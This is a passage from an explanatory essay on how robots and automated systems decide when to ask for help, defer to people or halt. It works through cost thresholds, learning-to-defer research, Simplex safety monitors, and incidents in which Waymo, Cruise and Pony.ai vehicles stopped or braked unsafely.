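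If the robot could not halt and ran no risk while waiting, it would ask whenever p exceeded 2/100 = 0.02, which is Chow's rule with c = 0.02. The risk of harm during the wait raises this threshold to 0.025.

Chow's rule does not require an exact probability. With c = 0.2, a program should answer "yes" whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. Similarly, the robot does not need to know whether p is 0.1 or 0.3, because it should ask in both cases. It does need to distinguish 0.02 from 0.03, because the right choice changes between them.

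Another observation is useful only if it could change the decision. Suppose the probability p that the bridge has changed is 0.1, so the robot would ask for help, with an expected loss of 4. A quick look at the bridge would detect a change 90% of the time and raise a false alarm 10% of the time. There is an 18% chance that the robot sees signs of a change, in which case p rises to 0.5 and it halts, with a loss of 10. Otherwise p falls to 0.012 and it continues, with an expected loss of 1.2. The average loss after looking is therefore 2.8, which is 1.2 less than asking straight away, so the robot should look if doing so adds a loss of less than 1.2. The same look would save nothing at p = 0.001, where the robot would continue whatever it saw, or at p = 0.9, where it would halt.

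### Learning whom to trust with a decision

These costs assume that the operator always gives the right answer. *Learning to defer* drops that assumption by training a system to compare its own chance of being right with that of a particular person. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the optimal rule, which is to defer when

P(m = y | x) ≥ max<sub>k</sub> P(y = k | x)

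where x is the case, y the correct label and m the person's answer. If the system gives its likeliest label a 70% chance, it should hand the case to someone who gets such cases right 80% of the time, but not to someone who gets them right 60% of the time. In the standard method, a neural network has one output for each label and an extra one for deferring. Training raises the extra output on cases that the person answered correctly, and the system defers when that output is the highest.

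The system therefore has a second reference model, which describes the person and can go out of date within hours. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Their own method takes account of the time and the person's recent record. They tested it on image classification with simulated people whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators. Compared with an ordinary deferral system, it raised combined accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7% with the first, from 91.5% to 93.7% with the second, and from 93.9% to 94.8% with the third.

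Most of this gain came from learning each person's usual pattern of accuracy in advance. Withholding all feedback about whether the person had been right lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when a simulated person unexpectedly got worse, but it still added only about 0.6 points in the example the researchers highlight.

The system learns whether the person was right only on the cases it hands over. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely defers cannot notice when a tired person has recovered, much as the agent in Sutton's maze never found the shortcut. They suggest deferring occasionally to check. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) describes a system that keeps learning while it works. In one simulation, two experts gradually swapped specialities, and the system changed the share of cases it sent to each accordingly.

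Robots that take spoken or written instructions can use conformal prediction to decide when to ask for help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced one such method, KnowNo, in which a language model proposes several next steps and gives each a probability. Developers first run calibration tasks with known answers and record the probability the model gave to each correct step. Suppose they run 99 tasks and want the robot's candidates to include the correct step 90% of the time. They use the tenth-lowest recorded probability, say 0.25, as the cutoff, and the robot keeps only steps at or above it as candidates. If someone then says "bring me the mug" and the model gives 0.5 to the red mug and 0.4 to the blue one, both are candidates, so the robot asks which to bring. If there is only one candidate, the robot acts on it.

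In simulation and on real robots, KnowNo reached the success rates users specified, with 10% to 24% less human help than methods that don't guarantee a success rate. The guarantee holds only if the person answers faithfully and new tasks resemble the calibration tasks. The second condition may no longer be true once the world has changed.

### When the model is confidently wrong

Mou and colleagues let the person change but assume that the relation between cases and correct labels stays the same. If that relation changes, the classifier's confidence still reflects the old one, so it may keep the cases it should hand over. Chow's rule has a similar weakness. According to the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), the rule is not appropriate when the confidence scores are only estimates.

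An error in the model's probabilities can lead to a large loss. Suppose the footbridge has a 30% chance of being closed, but the robot's model puts that probability, p, at 0.001. The robot continues, with an expected loss of 30, when asking would have meant a loss of 8. More precise thresholds would not help, because the error is in p. Gemini 3 had the same problem with the date, since a rule to search only when unsure does not trigger a search when the model is confident.

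An agent should consider more than its model's confidence when deciding whether to ask for help. It can also use the model's age, a disagreement with an independent sensor, or an outside report, such as a city's list of closed bridges. Random checks also help. If a robot asks its operator about a random one in a hundred decisions, whatever its confidence, the operator's time adds 0.02 to the average loss per decision. A permanent error that affects every decision then comes up for review after about a hundred decisions on average. That is too slow to prevent a first accident but may prevent many later ones.

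### Choosing a state to stop in

Halting requires a state that is safe enough to stay in, which driving standards call a *minimal risk condition*. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. In *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, the reasons for ending a trip include a mechanical breakdown, leaving the conditions the system was designed for, and a driver not responding to a request to take over. In the last case, the vehicle halts because its request for help has failed.

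The definitions do not specify where the car should stop. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance for the United Nations' rules on automated driving. The possible outcomes listed in the guidance include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway and driving to the nearest parking space. On a busy road, these carry very different risks. In an April 2026 proposal recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the engineering body SAE noted that the rules did not require manufacturers to report a car that reached this condition in an unsafe place.

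An agent also needs something that can stop it when its main software can't be trusted. The *Simplex architecture* is a common design for this. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a capable but unproven controller that normally runs the machine, a simple controller that can take over, and a monitor that switches between them. The simple controller typically just halts the machine or performs another basic safe manoeuvre. According to *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor can also return control to the capable controller once the machine is safe and stable.

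The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover. Suppose a robot drives at 2 metres per second and the simple controller brakes at 1 metre per second squared, so the robot needs 2 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can travel another 20 cm before the next check, so the monitor must switch when an obstacle is 2.2 metres away.

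This rule depends on the robot's speed and distance but not on p, so the monitor can stop a robot whose model is confidently wrong, provided a sensor detects the obstacle. A monitor might also help a fragile machine such as Hopper, which fell in simulation before any drift detector raised an alarm, because it could react to the robot's tilt without first establishing that anything had changed. But Hopper would need a more elaborate backup than a halt, since a one-legged robot can't simply freeze.

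The backup's own model can also go out of date. If a wet floor halves the robot's braking power, the robot needs 4 metres to stop, and braking 2.2 metres from the obstacle means hitting it at 1.3 metres per second. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that safe switching logic is limited by how well the designer knows which states the backup can recover from. Assuming weaker brakes is safer, but the backup then interrupts the main controller more often. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) adds that redundant components remain vulnerable to faults they share, and recommends using different algorithms or sensors. A backup that reads the same outdated map as the main controller offers little protection against errors in that map.

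### When stopping does the harm

In October 2021, a test car from the company Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) relays federal investigators' explanation that a diagnostic check could flag a harmless rounding difference as a mismatch in the car's location. The automated system shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. The alarm was false, and the crude response to it caused the crash. Switching off the software that steers a car doesn't bring it to a safe stop, because nothing is left to guide it there.

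The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) covers cars that park themselves. Under this regulation, a car that appears to have left its permitted area, for instance because of a temporary position error, has no ground to halt if it then confirms that it is still inside. Checking again is less disruptive than halting. If the car is damaged, however, the regulation requires it to go straight to a minimal risk condition.

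Sudden braking can also cause crashes. US regulators investigated the robotaxi company Cruise after complaints of inappropriate hard braking and several rear-end collisions, and closed the investigation in 2024 after a software recall. The Assembly's overview also cites a study in which 58% of the self-driving-car crashes reported to California between 2018 and 2022 were rear-end collisions. That figure doesn't show how many of those collisions followed unnecessary braking.

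Even a gentle stop can endanger people outside the car. In July 2026, Waymo robotaxis ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). In November, several more robotaxis caused traffic jams on flooded streets during a storm, and the company paused its service there (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

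### When a whole fleet asks at once

Asking for help had a large public test on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in streets that were already jammed. A Bloomberg report, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025), described videos of cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

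The cars had detected the change correctly and even had a suitable rule for it. What failed was the help they asked for.

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that in January Waymo declined to tell its state regulator in public how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. In a written filing, Waymo reported 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, staff had to retrieve it. Just over 800 cars entered the affected area, according to The Voice of San Francisco, so they averaged about two such stops each.

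The harm fell mostly on other people. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that at least three of the cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the mayor finally called Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road.

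A help desk that is large enough for independent requests can be far too small for shared ones. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026, for 3,000 cars. Suppose each car needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others. About 30 cars then need it at any moment, and the number almost never reaches 70. If an outage instead makes 400 cars ask within the same minute, and each answer takes a minute, the last car waits about six minutes. (Waymo has not published these rates, so the figures only illustrate the problem.)

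In the cost model, each car that asks raises the cost of asking for the others. A car still using a cost of 2 + 20p will join the queue when the true cost may be nearer 2 + 90p, where asking is never the right choice. The help desk could send each car an estimate of its waiting time, so the car can recalculate and perhaps pull over before it reaches the junction. It could also send one answer to every car at the same junction.

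Waymo's remedy is to send the whole fleet information about power outages so that the cars cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. The cars then don't each have to ask for help, which should work well in the next power outage. It would not help in a flood, and the next event that makes many cars ask for help at once may again be one that nobody planned for.

California's rules of April 2026 require companies to report every *immobilisation*, including whether several cars stopped at once. But the Assembly's overview defines an immobilisation as a stop in a traffic lane that requires someone to retrieve or drive the car. That definition would exclude more than 96% of the stops in the outage. The rules also require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement,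 Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Outsiders can't easily judge how much robotaxis depend on remote staff in ordinary traffic. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of seven companies would disclose how often those staff step in.

### When people stop responding

With the original costs, the robot starts to ask for help once there is a 2.5% chance that its map is stale. At that threshold, 39 of every 40 requests are unnecessary. Each request is worth sending if the operator gives it full attention, but an operator who receives mostly false alarms may stop doing that.

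Most of the evidence on this *alarm fatigue* comes from hospitals. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites estimates that 80% to 99% of alarms are false or clinically insignificant, and describes staff who silence, ignore or disable them. In one study cited in *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to alarms being silenced or ignored. *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* cites a finding that fatigue increases as the share of false alarms rises from 30% to 70%.

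Researchers who observed nurses at work found a similar problem. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* counted a response as ineffective if a nurse delayed, ignored the alarm, or silenced it without looking for the cause. Nurses responded ineffectively to 61% of alarms before they received a manual on handling alarms and to 53% afterwards. Some of those alarms were probably false, so ignoring them did no harm. The figures also may not apply to people who supervise robots, because their work is different.

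Even so, rates like these would change the robot's decision. If the operator overlooks a real change with probability e and tells the robot to go on, the expected loss from asking is 2 + 20p + 100ep. With e at 10%, the robot should halt above p = 0.27 instead of 0.4. With e at 53%, asking is the best choice only when p is between 0.074 and 0.11. At 61%, asking is never the best choice, and the robot should decide for itself whether to continue or halt. The robot may also have to guard against bad advice. According to Senator Markey's office, every company in his inquiry claimed that its cars would ignore dangerous instructions from remote staff, but a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on this.

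A designer can count the wear on the operator's attention as part of the penalty for each request. If that adds 2 to the penalty, the robot continues up to p = 0.05 and halts above 0.3, so it sends fewer requests and a larger share of them concern real changes. To estimate e, the designer can occasionally send the operator a recorded case in which the map is known to be wrong and check whether the operator notices.
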